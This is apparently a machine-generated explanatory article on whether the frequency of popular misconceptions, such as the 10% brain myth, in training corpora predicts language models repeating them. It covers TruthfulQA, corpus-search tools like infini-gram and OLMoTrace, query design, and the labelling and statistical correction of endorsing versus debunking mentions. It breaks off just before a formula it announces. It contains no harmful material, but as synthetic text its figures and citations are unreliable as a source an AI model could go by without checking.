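# Does the frequency of a misconception in training data predict whether language models repeat it?

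## Popular misconceptions and why a language model might repeat them

A popular misconception is a false claim that many people believe. One of the best known is that humans use only 10% of their brains. In fact, brain scans show activity in every region, even during sleep, and damage to almost any area impairs some ability. People have repeated the claim for about a century. It appeared in the 1929 *World Almanac*, and in 1936 the broadcaster Lowell Thomas included a version of it in his foreword to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. The 2014 film *Lucy* uses it as a premise.

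Belief in the claim is still common. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, surveyed American visitors to a research website and found that 36% of 3,045 members of the public endorsed it, as did 33% of 598 educators and 14% of 234 people who had taken many neuroscience courses. Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026), in *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, report that 72.8% of 269 university teachers in Ecuador endorsed a looser statement, that we use only a small part of the brain, though the teachers were a convenience sample. An even more common misconception in the American survey was that people learn better when teaching matches their "learning style", which 93% of the public believed.

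Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text on the web. Some of that text asserts the 10% claim, and some debunks it. Models sometimes repeat such misconceptions, but it is less clear whether how often a misconception appears in the training text predicts whether a model will repeat it.

### How a model learns from text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. To produce an answer, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

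The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For example, suppose the words "the share of the brain that humans use is" occur 100 times in the training text, followed by "10%" 70 times and "100%" 30 times. If the model gives "10%" a probability of q and "100%" the rest, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is smallest when q is 0.7, the fraction of times that "10%" follows those words in the text, regardless of which answer is true.

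Frequency matching is the hypothesis that real models, in general, give each competing answer a probability equal to its share of the training text. The arithmetic alone does not establish this, because a real model's training text seldom repeats exactly the same words a hundred times, and the model has to generalize across thousands of different wordings and settings.

A language model's pretraining corpus is the text on which it first learns to predict tokens. Companies usually keep theirs private, but a few developers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose corpus is public. The model was pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. According to *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on other models trained on the same corpus, about 76% of the mix comes from Common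 Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 0.04% from English Wikipedia. The corpus therefore includes a careful encyclopedia article on the 10% myth, but most of its text about brains presumably comes from ordinary web pages of every quality.

Pretraining, followed in Olmo 3 by two shorter stages of training on selected text, produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it will often continue with the kind of answer that tends to follow such questions on the web. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was post-trained on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Post-training can change an assistant's answers about the brain without changing the counts in the pretraining corpus, so any link between counts and answers should be easiest to see in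 base models.

### Imitative falsehoods and fabrications

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gave the standard formulation of the idea that models pick up misconceptions from their training text. It distinguishes two reasons why a model might produce a false statement. The first is that the model may have learned the training text too poorly. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. A better-trained model would make fewer such mistakes. The second is that the training objective itself may favour the false answer. The paper calls a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training text an "imitative falsehood". "Humans use 10% of their brains" is a plausible example.

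Fabrication is a different failure, in which the model invents an answer because the fact was rare or missing in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The terminology is unsettled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for false answers that fill such gaps, while *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. By the *HalluLens* definition, a model that repeats the 10% myth is not hallucinating, because plenty of its training text supports the answer.

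Studies of frequency need to separate repeated misconceptions from fabrications, because frequency should affect them in opposite ways. More text about an obscure chemist's birthday should make a model less likely to invent a date, while more text claiming that people use only 10% of their brains should make it more likely to repeat that claim. A study that counted all false answers together would mix the two effects.

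The source of an error isn't always easy to identify, though. TruthfulQA includes the question of what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, answered "about 20 percent", which is false but isn't the usual myth. The film *Limitless* uses a 20% version of the myth, and the brain consumes up to 20% of the body's energy, so GPT-J may have picked up the number from text about either. It may also have made the number up, and the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

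### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 short questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. The researchers put them to four families of models in several sizes and graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false. Because "I have no comment" would get a full score for truthfulness, they also graded whether each answer was informative.

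The best model, the largest GPT-3 with an added instruction to avoid common myths, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the human. With the default prompt, which lacked the instruction, the same GPT-3 was truthful only about 20% of the time. Its training data was the same under both prompts, so the number of times a misconception appears in that data can at best predict a model's answers under a given prompt.

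These scores come from models dating from 2019 to 2021. By 2025, newer models had saturated the benchmark, which Bang and colleagues attribute to its presence in training data. The explanation Lin and colleagues offered for the original scores has stayed relevant longer than the scores have.

That explanation rests largely on the finding that larger models were less truthful in most model families. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Imitation would produce this pattern because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the superstitions in it.

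The trend is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because small models often scored well by giving uninformative answers. The smallest GPT-3 was informative in 73% of its answers and the largest in 98%. The share of answers both true and informative rose with size, from 14% to 18%. But truthfulness also declined with size in a multiple-choice version, where the score depended on how much probability the model gave to the true reference answers compared with the false ones. Uninformative answers could not raise this score, and the largest GPT-Neo/J was still 12% less truthful than the smallest.

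Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so another possible explanation was that the questions exploited some quirk of phrasing unrelated to misconceptions. The researchers gave three arguments against this.

Larger GPT-Neo/J models did worse than smaller ones, as with GPT-3, although nobody had used GPT-Neo/J to select the questions. A falsehood learned from web text should also appear in another model trained on similar text, while an error caused by GPT-3's handling of syntax probably would not. On more than 80% of the questions, at least two of the largest models from the four families gave a false and informative answer. The models may have given different false answers, and TruthfulQA leaves to later work whether more diverse models produce the same kind of falsehood.

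TruthfulQA includes matched controls, made by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but it correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. On the controls, larger models were more truthful in every family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models scored high. This is probably the best of the three arguments, because the form of the question stays fixed and the error goes away when the subject changes.

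Rewording the questions left the scores about the same. GPT-3 said goldfish have a three-second memory both when asked how long their memory is and when asked how long they remember something. If the errors had depended on exact wording, they should have varied more between versions of a question.

Together these make it unlikely that a quirk of syntax explains most of the errors. The paper concedes that more "semantic" weaknesses are harder to rule out.

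### What TruthfulQA did not measure

The definition of an imitative falsehood refers to the training text, but Lin and colleagues never examined that text. They inferred from the models' behavior that the false answers had a high likelihood, and they present this conclusion as a belief supported by several lines of evidence. Their discussion gives the frequency explanation in one sentence, which says that models "are likely to repeat false claims that are often stated by humans". They did not count how often humans state the false answers to any of the 817 questions. They could not have done so for GPT-3's corpus, which OpenAI had not published, but GPT-Neo/J was trained on a public one.

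Later writers have tended to treat the question as settled. Kalai and colleagues call the copying of errors from training data "garbage in, garbage out" and cite TruthfulQA among the works that demonstrated it. They consider its statistics self-evident and leave it out of their formal analysis.

Yet the three arguments are consistent with more than one account of what the models learned. A web page that opens with "It is a myth that humans use only 10% of their brains" contains, word for word, what a believer would write. Training on that page raises the probability of "10%" after "humans use only", much as training on a believer's page does. The model can also learn from the words "It is a myth that", but how much it learns from them is an empirical question. Some of TruthfulQA's examples suggest that a model can pick up a false claim without anyone sincerely asserting it. GPT-3 answered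 that broomsticks can be used for flying, and that foxes should not eat grapes because they are too sour. Hardly anyone believes either claim. The likely sources are stories about witches and Aesop's fable, which mention these things without presenting them as facts.

The way TruthfulQA selected its questions complicates any attempt to add the missing counts. It tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437 of the final 817. The other 380 were written afterwards, drawing on that experience, and were not tested first. On a truth scale from 0 to 1, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.209 over all the questions and 0.284 over the untested 380, which implies about 0.14 over the 437 filtered ones.

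This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to expose a weakness, but a frequency study needs misconceptions that models reject as well as ones they repeat. The filter would have removed any misconception that GPT-3 correctly rejected, whether it was widely mentioned, which is evidence against the frequency explanation, or rarely mentioned, which is evidence for it. The remaining questions vary too little in whether models repeat the misconception, and that will usually make any real relation with frequency look weaker than it is. The 380 untested questions are a better sample, though the authors still wrote them expecting some models to fail. A list of misconceptions that someone compiled without consulting any model would be better still.

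To make the question testable, let a mention be any passage that states or refers to the misconception, whether or not it presents it as true. An endorsing mention presents the misconception as true, and a debunking mention presents it as false. The endorsing share is the number of endorsing mentions divided by the number of endorsing plus debunking mentions. Frequency studies have found that models recall true facts better when they are widely mentioned. A total count may work well enough for true facts because most mentions agree with one another, but mentions of a misconception often disagree. Suppose two misconceptions have 1,000 mentions each, with 900 endorsing and 100 debunking the first, and 100 endorsing and 900 debunking the second. The equal totals give no reason to expect different answers from a model, but frequency matching predicts that it will favour the first misconception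 and reject the second.

A study also has to state which of two existing definitions of model endorsement it uses: the model asserts the misconception in an answer it generates, or it gives the misconception a higher probability than the correct answer. The test is then whether separate counts of endorsing and debunking mentions, taken from a corpus the model was actually trained on, predict model endorsement better than the total number of mentions does.

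## How to count a misconception in a training corpus

A researcher has to find mentions of the 10% brain myth before sorting them into those that endorse it and those that debunk it. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents, and scanning them all for every query would be very slow. Researchers usually build an index once and search that instead.

### Searching trillions of tokens

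*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can count any string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some starting point in a text to the end, and the array lists the starting points of all the suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix.

Take the sentence "some say we use ten percent but we use everything" and number its words from 1 to 10. Its ten suffixes sort like this:

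| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | but we use everything |
| 2 | 10 | everything |
| 3 | 6 | percent but we use everything |
| 4 | 2 | say we use ten percent but … |
| 5 | 1 | some say we use ten percent … |
| 6 | 5 | ten percent but we use everything |
| 7 | 9 | use everything |
| 8 | 4 | use ten percent but we use … |
| 9 | 8 | we use everything |
| 10 | 3 | we use ten percent but we … |

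The middle column is the suffix array. Each occurrence of "we use" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, in rows 9 and 10. To count them, the program uses binary search to find the first and last matching rows. It checks row 5, which comes before "we use" alphabetically, so it rules out rows 1 to 5. Row 8 also comes too early, and row 9 matches, so row 9 is the first match. A similar search finds the last match in row 10, so the count is 2. Since each check halves the remaining list, a corpus of a trillion tokens needs only about 40 checks per search.

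The real index works the same way, except that it sorts tokens by their numerical codes instead of sorting words alphabetically. Its main drawback is the storage it needs, which is 7 bytes per token including the text. Liu and colleagues needed about two days on one 128-processor machine to index RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Because the array stores positions, the engine can also retrieve the documents behind a count, so researchers can check whether the matches are real mentions.

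A later version, infini-gram mini, compresses the text and index together. Its index for the July 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl takes 4.0 terabytes for 9.0 terabytes of text, according to its documentation page, *API Endpoint*. But infini-gram mini accepts only one string at a time, so it can't search for documents that contain both "10%" and "brain".

*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents the WIMBD platform, which has a counting tool and a search tool. The counting tool scans a whole corpus and tallies things such as duplicate documents or the most common phrases. The search tool uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that stores, for each word, a list of the documents containing it. For a query such as "brain AND percent", the engine finds the documents that are on both lists. It can report the number of documents and the number of occurrences.

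*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a query. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

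OLMoTrace is unsuitable for counting because of its ten-document limit, and it also misses rewordings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in computer code. After the researchers renamed the variables in longer snippets, OLMoTrace found only short matches that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. A match also does not show where the model learned something, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

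A researcher could still use OLMoTrace to find wordings to search for. But if the search phrases come from a model's false answers, the misconceptions the model repeats will get better queries, and so higher counts, than those it rejects. The counts would then correlate with the answers even if the misconceptions' actual frequency did not. The researcher should choose wordings for every misconception in the same way, without looking at the model's answers.

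### Which corpora are open to search

infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists the corpora that anyone can query over the internet. The table combines its token counts with what Elazar and colleagues and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, report about the models.

| Corpus | Tokens indexed | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 training data, all stages | 4.6 trillion | OLMo 2 |
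| DCLM-Baseline | 4.3 trillion | OLMo 2, as the web part of its mix |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.6 trillion | OLMo 2, in part (mainly papers, mathematics and encyclopedias) |
| RedPajama | 1.4 trillion | RedPajama-INCITE |
| The Pile | 383 billion | GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia |
| C4 | 198 billion | T5 |

With the index of the Pile, a researcher could now supply the counts that TruthfulQA lacked, at least for GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

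The list has no index for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The data is public, so a researcher could build one, but at 7 bytes per token, an index of the 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take up about 41 terabytes. OLMoTrace does cover Olmo 3, according to an announcement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

The newest option is Olmicro, a suite of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the release includes the training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). A researcher could use them to see whether a model starts to repeat a misconception as it trains on more mentions of the misconception, which a single finished model can't show.

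### Writing queries for the 10% myth

The table gives four possible infini-gram queries for counting mentions of the 10% myth in the OLMo 2 data, along with the errors to expect from each. Infini-gram evaluates OR before AND.

| Query | Likely to miss | Likely to include wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| `we only use 10% of our brain` | Almost every other wording | Very little |
| `10% of our brain OR 10 percent of our brain OR ten percent of the brain OR 10% of their brains` | "Imagine unlocking the other 90%" | "The tumor covered ten percent of the brain" |
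| `10% OR 10 percent OR ten percent AND brain OR brains` | "Most of your brain sits idle" | "10% of patients with brain injuries" |
| `10% OR 10 percent OR ten percent AND brain OR brains AND use OR uses OR using` | "A genius taps more than 10% of the brain" | "10% of patients who use this drug for brain tumors" |

The first query is precise but would probably catch only a small fraction of the mentions. The second catches more, partly because it uses shorter strings. One of them, "10% of our brain", matches every passage that contains the first query, so adding the two counts would count some mentions twice. The third query matches any wording that puts the number close to the brain, but it also brings in a lot of medical text. The fourth removes some of that text, but it also drops passages by believers who write "taps" or "accesses" instead of "uses".

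Small differences in spelling or capitalization can also change the count. infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "brain" may miss "brains" if the tokenizer splits that word differently. infini-gram mini matches characters, so a search for "brain" also finds "brains", but "Humans use" and "humans use" need separate searches.

AND queries have two further limits. By default, the terms must be within 100 tokens of each other, though the user can raise this to 1,000. And if a term has more than 50,000 matches, as "brain" surely does, the engine estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents, which the user can raise to 500,000. According to the documentation, this sampling can produce a count of zero for two common words that do appear together, such as "birds" and "oil". A slower but safer method is to retrieve all the passages that match a rarer phrase, such as "ten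 percent of", and search them for "brain" with an ordinary program.

Some decisions about what to count depend on the misconception. The survey of Ecuadorian teachers used the statement that we use only a small part of the brain, without giving a number. If a study asks a model about "10%", it isn't obvious whether to count text supporting the looser statement, a plot summary of *Lucy*, or an insult about someone using 10% of their brain. The researcher needs a written rule for such cases before reading any results.

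### Estimating the errors by reading samples

A good query has high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that mention the misconception. Recall is the share of all mentions in the corpus that the query retrieves.

Precision is easy to estimate from a random sample. Suppose the AND query returns 40,000 passages, and a researcher reads 200 at random and finds that 150 mention the myth. The estimated precision is 75%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the query has found about 30,000 real mentions. The researcher can also label each sampled passage as endorsing or debunking the myth, though this raises other difficulties.

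Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on relevant passages that the query didn't return. Reading random documents won't help much, because if one document in 100,000 mentions the myth, a reader could go through thousands without finding one.

A better method is to find mentions in some other way and check how many of them the query catches. For instance, a researcher could search for "brain myth", "unused brain" and "brain capacity", none of which requires the number. Suppose these searches find 10,000 real mentions, and the AND query also finds 6,000 of them. Its estimated recall is 60%, and the estimated total is 30,000 / 0.6, or 50,000 mentions. In general,

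estimated mentions = passages retrieved × precision / recall.

This assumes that the second set of searches is no more likely to find a mention the AND query caught than one it missed. In practice, both will tend to find long discussions of the myth that use all the standard terms and to miss passing remarks, so the true recall is lower than 60% and the true total is higher than 50,000.

Recall, the share of mentions a query finds, will vary between misconceptions, and this can distort which ones appear most common. If every query missed 40% of the mentions, the ranking wouldn't change. But nearly everyone who writes about learning styles uses the words "learning styles", while people can describe the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive in dozens of ways. With one query for each, the learning-styles count would be too high relative to the sugar count. Recall may also differ between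 endorsing and debunking mentions of the same misconception. Debunkers tend to state the myth in its standard form before rejecting it, while someone who believes we use only 10% of our brains may just promise to unlock the rest of your mind. The query will then make the endorsing share look too low. Researchers should therefore estimate precision and recall for each misconception and, if they have time to do the reading, for each kind of mention.

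### Choices that change the count

Even with a perfect query, researchers must decide what counts as one mention. infini-gram counts occurrences, so a page that repeats "10% of our brain" eight times adds eight to the total. WIMBD can count documents, in which case the page adds one. The document count seems closer to the number of people making the claim, but documents vary hugely in length. The longest document that Elazar and colleagues found in the Pile, a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social and behavioral sciences, very likely contains both "10%" and "brain" with no connection between them. For an AND query, it makes sense to require the terms to be close together and then count each document once.

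More than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are duplicates. The Pile's developers repeated some sources deliberately. A model trains on every copy, so a count of its training data should include duplicates. infini-gram's index of the Pile appears to include them, since it has the same number of documents as the version that Elazar and colleagues analyzed. A study of how many people independently state a misconception should remove duplicates. Exact matching would miss some of them, because the same list of "amazing facts" may appear on hundreds of sites with a different header on each.

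Developers discard much of the text they collect. DCLM-Baseline, which provides the web pages for OLMo 2, keeps only the 10% of a larger cleaned collection that a classifier rated highest. Counts from raw Common Crawl can therefore be a poor guide to how often a misconception appears in OLMo 2's training data.

Olmo 3's developers also repeated the pages they considered best. Ettinger and colleagues give an example of a sampling curve that drops the bottom 40% of web text by quality and includes the top 5% seven times. Suppose the original pool has 1,000 mentions endorsing a myth, with 400 in the bottom 40% and none in the top 5%. It also has 200 mentions debunking the myth, with 100 in the top 5% and none in the bottom 40%. If, for simplicity, everything in between appears once, the training text contains 600 endorsing mentions and 800 debunking ones. The endorsing share falls from 83% in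 the pool to 43% in the training text, which is enough to reverse the prediction of frequency matching. Ai2 has published both the pool and the final mix, and the mix is the one to count.

Repeated passes over the whole corpus matter less. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was trained on one pass through its pretraining mix, and the 32-billion-parameter version on about one and a half. The extra half pass adds exposures but should leave the endorsing share about the same.

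English queries find only English mentions of a misconception. This is a reasonable limitation for Olmo 3, whose developers kept only English documents among its PDFs, but a study of a multilingual model would also need to search for translations, such as "solo usamos el 10% del cerebro".

**Training stages.** Pretraining supplied over 99% of OLMo 2's training text, but the rest could have a disproportionate effect because it comes last and much of it is questions and answers, like the test. About 14% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage is synthetic question-and-answer text, some of it made from Reddit and Wikipedia. A question about the brain in that text may affect the model's answer more than a passing remark on a web page does.

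Counting each training stage separately is best. infini-gram has one index for OLMo 2's pretraining text and another for all its stages, so a researcher can run the same query on both and subtract the pretraining count from the total to get the count for the later stages. This count will be slightly too low, because OLMoTrace's developers left second-stage sources out of the combined index if they had already appeared in pretraining.

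Test questions often end up on the web and then in the training data. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports that many important benchmarks are heavily contaminated. A leaked copy of TruthfulQA would complicate a frequency study because it contains the 10% myth, which adds to the count, but also gives the correct answer to the question that the study asks. A researcher should search for the exact wording of each question and report the results with any documents containing it excluded. Standard filters aren't enough. For example, the filter that Liu and colleagues applied removes a document only if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences appear in the test data, so it would keep a long article that quotes one question.

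### Crawling permissions

The pages in a corpus also depend on which sites allow crawlers. Site owners can ask particular crawlers to stay away by publishing a file named robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Ettinger and colleagues say that the crawler they used to collect academic PDFs for Olmo 3 followed these files.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules about 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one of these crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023, while the figure for misinformation sites stayed below 10% throughout.

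Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed CCBot, the crawler that collects pages for Common Crawl, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. The study's list has about 4.7 reputable sites for every misinformation site. If a crawler followed these rules and skipped 45% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites, the ratio would drop to about 2.7.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured permissions, not the contents of any corpus, so the effect on training text is an inference. It is plausible for political and health news but less clear for old misconceptions such as the 10% myth, which probably come more from self-help pages, forums and trivia lists than from the kinds of site in the study. Developers may also make up for the loss by licensing news articles or filtering out unreliable sites. Still, permissions are a good reason not to use counts from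 an old corpus to study a new model. The Pile and C4 date from before sites began blocking AI crawlers, and a corpus collected today could have a higher endorsing share for the same claim even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Models with closed data

These counts aren't available for most widely used models. Elazar and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. An outsider can't tell how many mentions of the 10% myth such a model's training data contained, how often the developer repeated them, what the filters removed, or whether someone wrote training examples to correct the myth.

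When a model's training data is closed, researchers often use a public corpus as a substitute. The web post *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) describes open datasets such as Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb as giving "some proxy" for the closed ones. The quality of the proxy depends on the model. RedPajama was built to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, whose general recipe was known. The training data of its successor, Llama 2, is unknown, so RedPajama is only a guess at it.

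Most large corpora draw on the same web, so a misconception that is common in one is likely to be common in another. A public corpus can therefore give a rough ranking of misconceptions by total mentions. Researchers can repeat the count in several corpora to check how stable the ranking is. The share of mentions that endorse a misconception probably varies more between corpora, because it depends on filtering, repetition and crawling permissions, which differ between developers.

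Using a substitute corpus also makes negative results hard to interpret. If counts from RedPajama don't predict which misconceptions GPT-4 repeats, frequency may not matter, the counts may not match GPT-4's training data, or post-training may have corrected the answers. A researcher who tests an OLMo base model and counts misconceptions in its own training corpus can largely rule out the last two explanations.

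## Separating endorsing from debunking mentions and testing each count

A search for the 10% brain myth returns advertisements that assert it, articles that reject it and film reviews that do neither. To calculate the share of passages that endorse the myth, a person or a model first has to read and label each one.

### Five labels and some hard cases

Five labels cover most of what a search returns. The passages in the table are invented.

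| Label | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | Presents the myth as true | "You only use 10% of your brain. Our course unlocks the rest." |
| Debunking | Presents the myth as false | "Scans show activity all over the brain, so the 10% idea is wrong." |
| Neutral report | Reports the myth without taking a side | "A third of the teachers agreed that people use 10% of their brains." |
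| Fiction or joke | Uses the myth in a story or for a laugh | "The serum took hold, and Mara felt the idle nine-tenths of her brain wake up." |
| Irrelevant | Writes about something else | "About 10% of patients with brain injuries had seizures." |

Neutral reports and fiction are mentions, but they don't count toward the endorsing share. Fiction is worth counting separately because GPT-3's answer about flying broomsticks suggests that models pick up some false claims from stories. Irrelevant passages are not mentions.

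Many real passages fit less neatly. These are invented too.

| Passage | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "You Only Use 10% of Your Brain!" First line: "So the posters say, and the posters are wrong." | Debunking | The article rejects its own headline |
| "Since we use just 10% of our brains, imagine what meditation could do." | Endorsing | The writer takes the myth for granted |
| "Is it true that we only use 10% of our brains?" | Neutral report | The writer asks and doesn't answer |
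| "Sure, we use 10%, and the rest is packing foam." | Debunking | The writer is being sarcastic |
| "It's a myth that we use 10%. The real figure is 20%." | Depends on the study's definition | The writer rejects the number but believes we use only a small part |

The headline is the hardest case for a frequency study because its label depends on how much of the page the labeller reads. Someone who reads only the few words around "10% of your brain" will label it as endorsing. A language model in training also processes the headline before the correction, so "debunking" may not describe what the model learns from it. A researcher can label both the sentence and the whole document, then check whether the results depend on which label is used.

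Debunkers usually have to repeat a claim to reject it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies that opposed them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Debunkers also don't always write "myth" or "false". In *VaccineLies* (Weinzierl and Harabagiu, 2022), a collection of tweets about vaccine misinformation, one writer rejects the claim that countries banned the HPV vaccine by asking "WHAT vaccines are banned in the EU?" Sorting passages by keyword would miss replies like this.

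The label should describe the writer's attitude to the claim, whatever the labeller thinks of it. The assessors' guide from TREC (2021), an annual evaluation of search systems, has a good procedure for this. Assessors first decide whether a page would help someone answer a medical question, and then whether it supports the treatment or advises against it. They don't judge whether the page is correct and don't need to know the right answer. A study of misconceptions should also hide the language model's answers from the labellers, who might otherwise interpret ambiguous passages to fit the hypothesis.

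### Labelling by hand or with a model

People disagree about these labels fairly often. Weinzierl and Harabagiu had language experts mark tweets as accepting a false claim, rejecting it or taking no stance. At least two experts judged each of 1,000 tweets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63 for claims about COVID-19 vaccines and 0.67 for claims about HPV vaccines. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 200 documents from Olmo 3's training data for their stance on eight policy issues, and their average agreement was similar, about 0.65. It ranged from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection, so some misconceptions will probably be much easier to label than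 others.

Web pages also take a long time to read. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) reports that assessors got through only 35 of 50 medical questions. The pages came from the unfiltered version of C4, and the organizers suggest that plain text extracted from web pages is hard to read.

Most researchers therefore have a language model do the bulk of the labelling. The model can mistake a debunking passage for an endorsing one because it contains the myth. Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each text used a false claim or only mentioned it to oppose it. GPT-4 mislabelled 23% of the rebuttals as misinformation, but only 4% of the misinformation as rebuttals. If 30% of the passages about a myth endorse it, a model with these error rates will label 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.23 of them as endorsing, which is about 45%.

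When the researchers asked GPT-4 only whether a text was misinformation, it wrongly flagged 10% of the rebuttals. It made fewer of these errors when the prompt also explained the difference between using a claim and mentioning it.

Labelling models have improved since then, though they still make many mistakes. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on separating misleading claims from questions and personal experiences in 390 Reddit posts about cancer. The two models it selected caught 98% of the misinformation, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.89. If both figures describe the misinformation label, precision was about 82%, so nearly one in five posts labelled as misinformation was something else, which would again inflate an endorsing count.

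Error rates from one subject may not hold for another. Weinzierl and Harabagiu trained a small classifier on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, and it recognized 80% of the tweets that rejected a false claim about the vaccines. A version trained only on HPV tweets recognized 55%. The share recognized among tweets that accepted a claim fell less, from 91% to 74%.

### From a sample to a count

Nobody needs to label every passage. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, estimated how many documents in open corpora supported each of 12 disputed medical claims. They started from all the documents that contained both of a claim's key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism". Because the two terms were often on the same page by coincidence, they kept only documents where the terms were within 200 characters of each other, up to 100 per claim. GPT-4o labelled each of these as supporting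 the claim, opposing it or unclear. The researchers then scaled up:

endorsing documents = (endorsing labels / all labels) × share with the terms close together × documents containing both terms.

Suppose 200,000 documents contain both "10%" and "brain", and the terms are close together in 20% of them, or 40,000. A researcher labels a random sample of 100 of these and finds 31 endorsing, 44 debunking and 25 that are neither. The researcher would then estimate that 12,400 of the 40,000 documents endorse the misconception and 17,600 debunk it.

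The margin of error for a proportion p in a random sample of n documents is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 31% of 100 documents, it is 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 22% to 40%, or from about 8,800 to 16,000 endorsing documents. The endorsing share, which leaves out the 25 other documents, is 31/75, or 41%. Its margin is wider, at 11 points, because the sample is smaller. Halving either margin requires labeling four times as many documents.

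Sampling error is largest, relative to the count, for the rarer label. If only 4 of the 100 documents debunked a myth, the margin of error would be almost 4 points, and the true number of debunking documents could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. An analysis that uses the logarithms of the counts is sensitive to these proportional errors. The researcher can reduce them by labeling more documents until each myth has at least 30 or so of each kind, if that many exist.

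### Correcting for labelling errors

A larger sample doesn't correct the error introduced by a model that systematically mislabels debunking passages. But if a researcher knows how often the model makes each type of mistake, a standard formula corrects the estimated share of endorsing mentions.

Take only the passages that endorse or debunk the myth. Sensitivity is the proportion of endorsing passages that the model labels as endorsing. Specificity is the proportion of debunking passages that it labels as debunking. The passages labelled as endorsing include correctly labelled endorsing ones and mislabelled debunking ones, so

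observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for faulty medical tests:

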